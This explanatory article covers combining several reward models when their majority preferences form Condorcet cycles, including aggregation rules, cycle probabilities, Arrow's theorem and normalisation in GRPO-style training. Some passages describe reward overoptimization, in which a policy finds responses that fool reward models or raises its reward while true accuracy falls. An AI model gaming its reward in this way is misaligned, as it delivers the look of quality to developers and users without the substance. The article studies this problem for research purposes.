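# Combining several reward models when their majority ranking forms a cycle

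## Reward models, ensembles and majority cycles

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to predict how good the response is or how much people would prefer it. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human graders because paying people to read every output would cost too much. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

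Any one reward model makes mistakes, so developers often score each response with several of them. Such a set is called an ensemble, and each reward model in it is a member. Even when each member ranks the responses consistently, the majority ranking can form a cycle, in which most members put A above B, most put B above C, and most put C above A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in the eighteenth century. Developers still need a target for training the policy, so they use an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the members' scores or rankings into one score, one choice or one distribution over responses. When the majority ranking forms a cycle, the outcome depends heavily on which rule they pick.

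### From comparisons to scores

People find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write down what makes an answer good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, trace reward modelling to this asymmetry. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer then looks for scores that would explain the marks, usually with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of response y, the formula puts the probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ at

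P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. To fit the model, the developer takes each marked pair, subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred one's to get the gap, and computes log(1 + e^−gap). The result is about 0.05 when the preferred response leads by three points and about 3.05 when it trails by three. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total over all pairs.

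Developers normally build a reward model by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. A second type, which *RRC* (2026) calls generative, is a language model that writes its verdict in words. The type matters little for aggregation, and an ensemble member can even be a ranking without scores, such as a preference order sampled from a population.

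The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score that a reward model gives on one prompt doesn't change its predictions. This is harmless with a single reward model, but the lowest score across several models is meaningless if each model has its own zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, handled this by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Another fix is to shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's responses average zero.

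### What the members stand for

The case for using several reward models is that models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate on new data of the same kind and still disagree about which response is best. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on new data of the kind they had trained on. For the largest size on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 sampled responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Disagreement grew further as training moved the policy away from its starting point. Accuracy on held-out comparisons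 is therefore a poor guide to which reward model to trust on responses found by search.

Such an ensemble can be treated as a set of noisy estimates of one true score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, training five reward models that differed only in their random seed. Any disagreement then means that at least one model is wrong, and combining the models is a statistical problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this argument with a bound that relates the true gain from training to the distance between the combined score and the true one.

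The other reading is that the members represent different people, or different kinds of people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) requires an ensemble to satisfy pairwise calibration, meaning that for every pair of responses, the share of members that favour one should match the share of annotators who do. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds of the ensemble (by weight) should too. The members are not estimates of a single target, so a member that disagrees with the rest may be an accurate model of a minority.

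The two readings can start from the same labels. Human annotators agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time. Coste and colleagues imitate this in their experiments by flipping a quarter of the labels at random, which makes disagreement pure noise. In the calibration paper, Halpern and colleagues treat the same kind of disagreement as the information they want. Real ensembles probably contain some of both, and a developer can't tell from the scores how much of each.

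A majority cycle means different things under the two readings. If there is one true order of quality, it cannot contain a cycle, so at least one of the majority verdicts must be wrong, and a good rule tends to identify which. If the members stand for people, the cycle may accurately describe what the group wants. There is then no true order to recover, so a rule must be justified by something other than accuracy, such as fairness or avoiding bad outcomes for anyone.

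### Two ways of applying pressure

Developers use two main methods to get high-scoring responses from a policy. The simpler is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

Researchers usually express that pressure as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this figure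 is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when every individual response is very improbable, as with long free-form text, and n is not too large.

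The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy),

where β sets how much the developer charges for drifting away from the start. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). So with β at 3, a three-point lead multiplies a response's odds against its rival by 2.7. With β at 0.5, the same lead multiplies them by about 400.

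KL divergence is a decent measure of optimization pressure within either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, but a bad way to compare the two. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get a comparable result. A policy can also drift in directions unrelated to reward, which increases the divergence without adding optimization pressure.

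### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is the stage at which further optimization keeps raising the reward score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically, using a method that most later work has copied. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized the policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

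The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it fitted the formula d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the best policy. Gao and colleagues chose this form using searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they extended the search to 60,000.

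If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed error, picking responses with higher proxy scores would still pick better responses on average, though the proxy would increasingly overstate how much better. The fall in true score therefore requires another kind of error, such as rare responses that a reward model scores far too high and that a short search seldom finds.

More recent work links the turning point to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a 70-billion-parameter gold model and find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization no longer increases the achievable gain. Going from a thousand comparisons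 to a million doubles log M, which raises this ceiling by only about 40%.

Using several reward models does not rule the problem out either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded answers to school maths problems with the average verdict of four evaluator models, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy improved for a while, then declined while the averaged reward kept rising.

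### The example table

This example compares the rules using three ensemble members, M1, M2 and M3, that score five responses to one prompt. Their scores already have the same zero point.

| Response | M1 | M2 | M3 | How the search comes across it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 4 | Within a few samples |
| B | 7 | 7 | 2 | Within a few samples |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | Within a few samples |
| D | 18 | 2 | 1 | Only in a wide search; a poor response that fools M1 |
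| E | 12 | 9 | 8 | Only in a wide search; a poor response that fools all three |

Suppose an ensemble of three reward models ranks three responses, A, B and C. M1 ranks them A, B, C, M2 ranks them B, C, A, and M3 ranks them C, A, B. Each model's ranking is consistent, but the majority ranking is a cycle, because two of the three models rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

| Comparison | M1 | M2 | M3 | Majority |
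|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 4 to 2 | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B against C | 7 to 4 | 7 to 5 | 2 to 5 | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C against A | 4 to 10 | 5 to 3 | 5 to 4 | C, by 2 to 1 |

This is a majority cycle, also known as a Condorcet cycle. Longer cycles exist, but Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, barring ties, any set of responses with a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three, so the three-response example loses little generality. Giving the members unequal weights does little to prevent the cycle. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) work through the same three rankings with arbitrary weights in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, and the cycle persists unless one ranking carries at least half the total weight, in which case that member alone decides the result.

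A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. None of A, B and C is a Condorcet winner, since each loses to one of the others.

A wider search is more likely to find D and E. Suppose the starting policy writes D once in a thousand samples, and E just as rarely. A best-of-4 search finds at least one of them less than 1% of the time, and a best-of-1,000 search does so about 86% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues show real examples of both kinds of reply. As with D, one reward model gave an off-topic reply a high score and others did not. As with E, every member of the ensemble gave a high score to a long-winded reply that never answered the question. A mistake that all members make in the same direction, as they do with E, is a shared error.

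E also shows that a Condorcet winner can be a bad response. It beats A, B and C by 3 to 0 and D by 2 to 1, so adding it produces a Condorcet winner even though A, B and C still form a cycle.

### Where a single score cuts the cycle

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both use one score per response, and scores cannot form a cycle. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so the scores cannot reflect the 2-to-1 majority for C over A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explain this obstacle using the Bradley-Terry formula. To reproduce a two-thirds majority, a score gap has to equal log 2, about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to 2.08, but the gaps between any three scores, taken in order around a cycle, always add up to zero.

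Scores cannot represent a majority cycle even if they only have to match which response each majority prefers, not the exact percentages. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, scores that agree with every majority exist if and only if there is no cycle. A more capable reward model does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Dong and colleagues show that a model that distinguishes more responses can expose cycles that a cruder model hides by giving different responses the same score.

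Any rule that gives each response a single score removes the cycle, even if its designer never considered cycles. It can overturn one or two of the three majorities (A over B, B over C, and C over A), or it can give all three responses the same score and leave the choice to the starting policy. Rules differ in which majorities they overturn and on what grounds.

The majorities give no reason to choose one response over the others, because all three are 2 to 1. The rankings don't either. Replacing A by B, B by C and C by A throughout turns M1's ranking into M2's, M2's into M3's and M3's into M1's, which leaves the set of three rankings unchanged. A rule that treats all members alike and all responses alike, and uses only the members' rankings of these three, therefore cannot pick one without a tie-break. The alternatives are to use more information, such as the size of the score gaps or the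 presence of other responses, or to spread probability over all three. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, notes that in voting generally, different rules can pick different winners from the same preferences.

Score gaps may be a good way to break the cycle, but using them requires justification. M1's scores for A, B and C span six points, M2's span four and M3's three. M1's wider span might mean that it detected larger differences in quality, but it could equally result from cleaner training labels or from output that nobody rescaled. If the models represent people, we must also justify letting one person's six points outweigh another's three.

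Optimization then magnifies the reward gaps that the rule produces. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability when optimization pressure is high. Suppose a rule puts one response in the cycle ahead of the next by a tenth of a point. With β at 1, that lead raises its odds against the next response by about 10%. With β at 0.01, it raises them about 22,000-fold, and the policy will hardly ever produce the other response.

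## How often the rankings of reward models form cycles

As a baseline, suppose three reward models each rank three responses at random. Their majority ranking then forms a cycle in 1 of 18 cases (5.6%). Each model can put the responses in 6 orders, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. The majority forms a cycle only if one model ranks the responses ABC, another BCA and the third CAB, or if one ranks them ACB, another CBA and the third BAC. Each of these two sets of orders can be assigned to the three models in 6 ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations are cyclic.

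Adding more reward models raises the chance of a cycle only a little. The chance is 6.9% with five models and levels off near 8.8% as the number of models grows, if that number is odd. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) tabulates such probabilities under the same assumption, which voting theorists call impartial culture.

Extra responses raise the odds of a cycle far more. The table below gives the odds for three members who rank at random. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) computes the cycle figures for five and nine responses as a baseline for a study of real rankings. The other entries follow from the same assumption.

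| Responses | At least one majority cycle | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 32% | 16% |
| 9 | 86% | about 30% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 91% |

The columns differ because a majority ranking can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response. In the example table, A, B and C form a cycle, but E beats all of them and is the Condorcet winner. With five responses, about half of the cyclic cases have a Condorcet winner.

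### When some responses are better than others

A single reward function can agree with every majority only if there is no cycle, so the middle column also gives the chance that no reward function can represent the votes. Nobody thinks reward models rank at random, so Liu and colleagues used the Luce model, which gives each response a weight. A member picks its top response with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from the rest in the same way, and so on. If A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, a member ranks A above B three-quarters of the time.

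If the weights in the Luce model stay between fixed limits, the chance of avoiding every cycle still shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. This is because the responses can be split into separate groups of three. The order within each group is independent of the order within the others, and each group's chance of forming a cycle is at least some fixed positive number. With random rankings that chance is 1/18, so the probability that none of 100 groups forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. Unequal weights can lower the chance per group, but with enough groups at least one cycle is still very likely.

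The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the exact rate for random rankings and an odd number of members, and Liu and colleagues showed that it carries over to the Luce model, apart from logarithmic factors. For n responses and m members, the chance shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three members this is 1/√n, so four times as many responses halve the chance of a winner. With five members it is n^(−2/3), and with many members it approaches 1/n.

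Having one strong favourite doesn't change the rate. If one response has ten times the weight of every other, a member choosing among 1,000 responses still ranks it first only about 1% of the time. The chance of a winner also still goes to zero if a few members don't follow the Luce model. In an ensemble of five, for example, it is enough for four members to follow the model, and the fifth can have any ranking.

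### Why real ensembles should cycle less

These theorems describe what happens as the number of responses goes to infinity, and their constants depend on how far apart the weights are. More importantly, they assume that the members' errors are independent, but reward models trained on the same data tend to make similar errors.

A toy calculation shows how much a shared ranking reduces cycles. Suppose each of three reward models copies a common ranking with probability ρ and otherwise ranks at random. If at least two copy it, they form a majority on every pair, so no cycle can occur. The probability of a cycle among three responses is therefore (1 − ρ)²(1 + 2ρ)/18. This is 2.8% at ρ = 0.5, half the rate for random rankings, and 0.6% at ρ = 0.8. The common ranking may be a bad one, so a low cycle rate is not evidence that the models are right.

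Some kinds of disagreement can't produce a cycle. The best known of those that Gordienko and colleagues review is single-peakedness, where the responses lie along one line, say from short to long, and each member has a favourite point and likes responses less the further they are from it. An odd number of such members never forms a majority cycle, even if they all have different favourites. With three responses, single-peakedness requires that one of them is nobody's last choice. In the example table, M1 puts C last, M2 puts A last and M3 puts B last, so their rankings can't be single-peaked.

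Voting theorists have long criticized random rankings as unrealistic. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations with a spatial model common in political science. With 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time for three alternatives and 59% of the time for 50. Structure in the preferences makes a Condorcet winner more likely, but the chance still falls as the number of alternatives grows.

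Cycles can be more common than they are under random rankings. If each of three members draws its order from only ABC, BCA and CAB, they form a cycle with probability 6/27, or 22%. Close votes also make cycles more likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) studies large random electorates in which every pairwise vote is nearly tied. The eight possible combinations of three majority results are then equally likely, and two of them are cycles, so the chance of a cycle rises from 8.8% to 25%.

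This could matter for search, because the responses that remain after a long search all score well and may be hard to separate. Reward models also agree less as training moves the policy away from its starting point. A cycle rate measured on ordinary samples could therefore underestimate the rate among the responses compared later in training.

### Cycles at the top and lower down

How much a cycle matters depends on its position in the ranking. Liu and colleagues show that, barring ties, any set of responses splits in exactly one way into ordered groups. Each group is either a single response or a cycle, and every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one. The responses in the example table split into E, then the cycle of A, B and C, then D, which loses to every other response by 2 to 1.

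If E is available, a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner picks E, so the cycle doesn't matter. A short search seldom finds E, which usually leaves a choice among the three responses in the cycle. A long search does find E, but E fools all three reward models.

Even a cycle low in the order has a cost for a developer who fits one reward model to the pooled votes. Dong and colleagues put a lower bound on it. For any three responses, let C be the sum around the loop of the score gaps needed to match the votes, which came to 2.08 for A, B and C. The further C is from zero, the worse any scores must fit. The extra prediction loss is at least

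(1/18) × the average of κC² over randomly drawn triples,

where κ is p(1 − p) for the most lopsided of the three votes. The bound covers any reward whose predictions are no more lopsided than the votes themselves.

For A, B and C, κ is 2/9. The best single reward gives all three the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. If a developer draws both responses in each comparison uniformly from the three, allowing repeats, this adds 0.038 to the log loss per comparison, while the bound gives 0.012. More data or a larger network can't remove that added loss. Cycles with narrow majorities add little loss, because the bound depends on the square of the majorities' distance from 50%. A cycle of three 51% majorities would give a bound more than 250 times smaller.

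### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have counted majority cycles across an ensemble of scalar reward models. This is odd, because anyone who has scored a batch of responses with several reward models already has the data, and only needs to tally the pairwise votes and check for cycles of three responses.

The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues treated metrics as voters and 23 language models as candidates, using results from the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 was the briefest, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. These rankings rotate in the same way as those in the example table. They found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

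That number makes cycles seem more common than they are, because a single cycle was enough to count and the search covered up to about 30,000 combinations per subject, pairing every set of three metrics from a list of six with every set of three language models. The same paper reports that with three metrics and three language models, 1.7% of cases were cyclic, compared with 5.6% for random rankings. With nine language models, the rates were 20% and 86%.

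How often cycles formed depended heavily on the choice of metrics. Three accuracy metrics never formed a cycle, unsurprisingly, since they were slight variants of one another. Combining one accuracy metric with speed and brevity failed to give a consistent ranking 19% of the time. By analogy, an ensemble whose members differ only in random seed should rarely produce cycles, while one that combines separate models for helpfulness, brevity and safety should produce them much more often.

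The paper ranked seven classifiers on 80 machine-learning datasets from the OpenML collection, using accuracy and two measures of running time. The majority ranking formed a cycle on 40 of the datasets, but on 21 of those, one classifier still beat all the others, so the cycle was only among lower-ranked classifiers.

Other studies test language models as judges that compare two responses at a time. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare the outputs of three language models on the same instruction, showing each pair in both orders. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 4% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions,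 no cycle remained among 20 language models.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard measure, the Cycle Incidence Rate. A judge compares all six pairs among four responses to each prompt, and the rate is the share of prompts where its verdicts contain a cycle. The rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, while deciding each pair by coin flip would give 62.5%. The wording of the judge's instructions affected the rate about as much as the choice of judge. One judge's rate ranged from 2.3% to 6.7% across four versions of the instructions, and the version with the fewest cycles was also the least accurate, partly because it produced more ties.

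*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to some inconsistent group. The method counts a pair as tied if the judge's verdict changes when the two responses are shown in the opposite order. Ties can link many responses into one group, so the 68% is not comparable with the 5 to 8%.

None of these judge results apply to an ensemble of reward models. A judge can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but a scalar reward model can't. In an ensemble, the cycle appears only when the members vote. Each member is already consistent, so trying to make it more consistent would not help.

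### Noise or real conflict

*Voting with the Graph* treats cycles as measurement error to filter out. Its method, Topological Consensus Rewards, starts with a judge's verdicts on every pair of responses. It puts responses that beat all the rest at the top of a ranking and responses that lose to all the rest at the bottom, and it orders the others by wins minus losses. It then deletes every verdict that contradicts the ranking. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses in the remaining verdicts.

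The argument for this assumes that there is a true ranking and that each verdict is independently correct with some probability p above one half. A badly wrong verdict, one that ranks a very poor response above a very good one, conflicts with correct verdicts about nearly every response in between. It therefore appears in roughly p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as a correct verdict, or four times as many when p is 0.8. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the verdicts the method deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts.

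In the example table, the method puts E first and D last, which leaves A, B and C with one win and one loss each. An arbitrary tie-break then decides which of them comes next. If it chooses A, the method deletes the vote for C over A, and the final rewards rank the three in the order A, B, C. If it chooses B, the order is B, C, A. According to the paper, its theory is weak when there are only three responses.

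Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with these rewards brought a modest gain on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The model scored 52.9, compared with 51.6 when trained with plain win rates, and the standard deviation between runs was about 1. Yu and colleagues also trained a judge after filtering out the verdicts that caused inconsistency, which were about a fifth of their data. The judge became far more consistent, but its agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

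Dong and colleagues take the opposite view of cycles. They model annotators as people who want different things, so a cycle in the pooled votes reflects real differences between them. Deleting the vote for C over A would then mean overruling two people out of three just to remove the cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues also want to keep the conflict, and favour training methods that randomise among the options in the cycle.

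Both sides can be right about different ensembles, and a developer can run some checks. Gordienko and colleagues define a cycle's buffer as the smallest score gap among the votes that make up its majorities. In the example table the buffer is one point, because the majority for C over A depends on M3 scoring C at 5 and A at 4. If M3 had scored A slightly above C, A would have beaten both B and C, and there would be no cycle. So if retraining M3 with a new random seed typically moves its scores by a point or more, noise is a good explanation for the cycle.

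Retraining the reward models with new random seeds is a better test of whether a cycle is random than looking at the gaps. A cycle that comes from the seeds should disappear or change direction. If each model learned from a different group of annotators, and each group's model still ranks the responses the same way after retraining, the cycle is probably not random. *Voting with the Graph* similarly suggests looking for patterns that recur across many samples.

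A cycle that persists after retraining may still not reflect people's preferences. M1 might consistently score long answers higher even though none of its annotators prefer them. The only way to rule that out is to have people from each group rank A, B and C.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

If a cycle is real, it is tempting to look for a cleverer way of combining the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that there are limits to this. His theorem concerns rules that turn every possible combination of the members' rankings into one overall ranking of three or more responses. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

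- If every member ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each member orders A and B, and not on where any member puts C. The usual name for this is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single member's preferences always decide the result.

Every majority in the example cycle is 2 to 1. A rule that treats all members alike and all responses alike, and looks only at the votes on each pair, therefore has to treat the three pairs the same way. Following all three majorities gives a cycle, and so does reversing them, so the rule can avoid a cycle only by calling every 2-to-1 vote a tie.

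Suppose the members' orders were ABC, BAC and ACB instead. The votes on A against B and on B against C are both 2 to 1, so the rule ties A with B and B with C. A must then tie with C, even though all three members prefer A to C. Arrow's proof reaches the same contradiction without assuming equal treatment, assuming instead that there is no dictator.

Most practical rules that use only rankings give up independence, so adding an option can change the order of two others. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models by their average position across three metrics, adding a sixteenth could reverse the order of two of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Similarly, an ensemble of reward models could change its order of A and B because the search also found D.

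The theorem doesn't apply if the members disagree only in ways that can't form cycles, such as when their rankings are single-peaked. It also doesn't apply to rules that use the scores themselves. Adding up the members' scores ranks A above B whenever every member does, compares A with B using only the scores of A and B, and doesn't have to let one member's ranking decide every result. But the developer has to accept that a three-point gap from M1 means as much as a three-point gap from M3.

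## Averaging the scores

The simplest rule is to average the reward models' scores for each response. In the example table, A's scores total 17, B's 16 and C's 14, so A has the highest average, and a best-of-n search with only these three candidates returns A.

Averaging the scores breaks the cycle by taking into account how strongly each member prefers one option to another. M1 puts A six points above C, while M2 and M3 prefer C by only two points and one point. A therefore finishes three points ahead of C in total, which reverses the 2-to-1 majority for C. The other two majority preferences hold, since A beats B by one point in total and B beats C by two.

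Best-of-n makes the same choice whether it uses the total or the average. The gaps between totals are three times as large as the gaps between averages, so in reinforcement learning, training on the total with a given β is the same as training on the average with a third of that β. A's average is a third of a point higher than B's, which multiplies A's odds against B by 1.4 at β = 1 and by 28 at β = 0.1.

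### What a point means

A wins because a point from M1 counts as much as a point from M2 or M3. If M1's scores were half as large, the totals would be 12, 12.5 and 12, and B would win. If they were a quarter as large, the totals would be 9.5, 10.75 and 11, and C would win. A developer who can choose M1's scale can therefore make any response in the cycle win without changing any member's ranking or any majority vote.

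Adding a constant is harmless by comparison. If M2 scored every response to this prompt 100 points higher, all the totals would rise by 100 and their order would stay the same. The optimal policy in reinforcement learning wouldn't change either, because the constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero points arbitrary, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that they can differ from prompt to prompt, but they don't affect which response has the highest mean.

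The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the same requirement for adding up people's welfare. Each person's scale may have its own zero point, but all the scales must share a unit. Without a shared unit, Arrow's impossibility result still holds, even though each person's numbers contain more information than a ranking.

Bradley-Terry training gives scores a kind of unit, since a one-point gap means a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. But that chance depends on who labelled the data and how carefully. Suppose M1 was trained on clean labels and gives two responses a three-point gap. Randomly flipping a quarter of those labels would shrink the best-fitting gap to about one point. The scales of two reward models can therefore differ threefold even when both reflect the same judgments of quality.

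The unit also measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the scores differ by 2.3 points, and training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of producing the second response rather than the first by about ten.

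### Setting the scale in advance

One repair is to standardise each member's scores with constants fixed before any search begins. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract one constant from each member's scores and divide by another, estimating both on data kept apart from training, search and evaluation. The natural choices are the mean and standard deviation of the member's scores. Since the constants don't depend on what the search finds, a newly sampled response can't change the order of the others.

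Standardising can still change the winner. If M1's scores on the held-out data vary twice as much as M2's and M3's, standardising halves M1's relative influence, and B wins. Whether that is an improvement depends on why M1's scores vary more, which the held-out scores don't show. Afrin and Shihab also warn that replacing scores with ranks does not by itself make them suitable for adding. They suggest fitting every evaluator to a common target if the raw numbers aren't evenly spaced. For example, isotonic calibration learns a never-decreasing curve from score to measured quality. This needs some trusted measurements of quality.

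Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty during training that acts on the sum of the two scores in each pair. It hardly affects the gap between them, so it fixes the zero point but does little to fix the scale. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, already have a definite zero point. An ensemble that uses only the mean does not need the penalty.

### Normalising within the sampled group

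Many developers now set the reward scale during training, using the responses they sample. They usually do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

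The standard practice with several rewards is to add them and then normalise the total. This divides the total for every response in the group by the same number, so the responses stay in the order given by the plain sum, and the reward with the largest range still dominates. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards, one of which accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a study of image generators, says that such an imbalance is extremely hard to correct by tuning the weights.

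*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of the two steps. Its method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. This is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. For example, suppose two yes-or-no rewards score a group of two responses, and one response receives neither reward. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it receives one reward or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

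A side effect is that how much one member's points count relative to another's now depends on what else is in the group. The simplest example rescales each member's scores so that its lowest score in the group becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In a group of A, B and C, A gets 1 from M1, 0 from M2 and 0.67 from M3, and wins with 1.67 against 1.5 for each of the others. Adding D widens the range of M1's scores from 4 to 10 to 4 to 18, so its six-point preference for A over C shrinks from 1 to 0.43. M2's and M3's preferences for C over A shrink much less, so C wins. GDPO, which uses standard deviations instead, gives the same reversal.

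| Scores used | Group | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw totals | A, B, C | 17 | 16 | 14 | – | A |
| Raw totals | A, B, C, D | 17 | 16 | 14 | 21 | D |
| Each member rescaled to 0–1 | A, B, C | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 | – | A |
| Each member rescaled to 0–1 | A, B, C, D | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.60 | 1.00 | C |
| Each member divided by its standard deviation | A, B, C | 0.22 | −0.09 | −0.13 | – | A |
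| Each member divided by its standard deviation | A, B, C, D | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.48 | −0.74 | C |

D comes last in both normalised versions, but its scores still determine which of the others comes first. An extra response can have this effect without a high score from any member. If the group contained A, B, C and a garbled response that M1 scored at −10, M2 at 3 and M3 at 2, the 0–1 totals would again put C first, although no member scores the garbled response above A. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Arrow, who noted in 1951 that adding or deleting such hopeless options can change the result.

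Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that adding scores rescaled to 0–1 over the available options is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. The overall preferences must be rational in the standard sense for choices under risk, respect unanimity, treat members alike and ignore options that aren't available. A final axiom requires that removing options not change the order of the rest, provided that each removed option lies within the range of scores that every member gives the remaining options. D breaks that condition for all three members, since M1 scores it above A, B and C, and M2 and M3 score it below them, so the axiom doesn't guarantee that removing D preserves the order of the other three.

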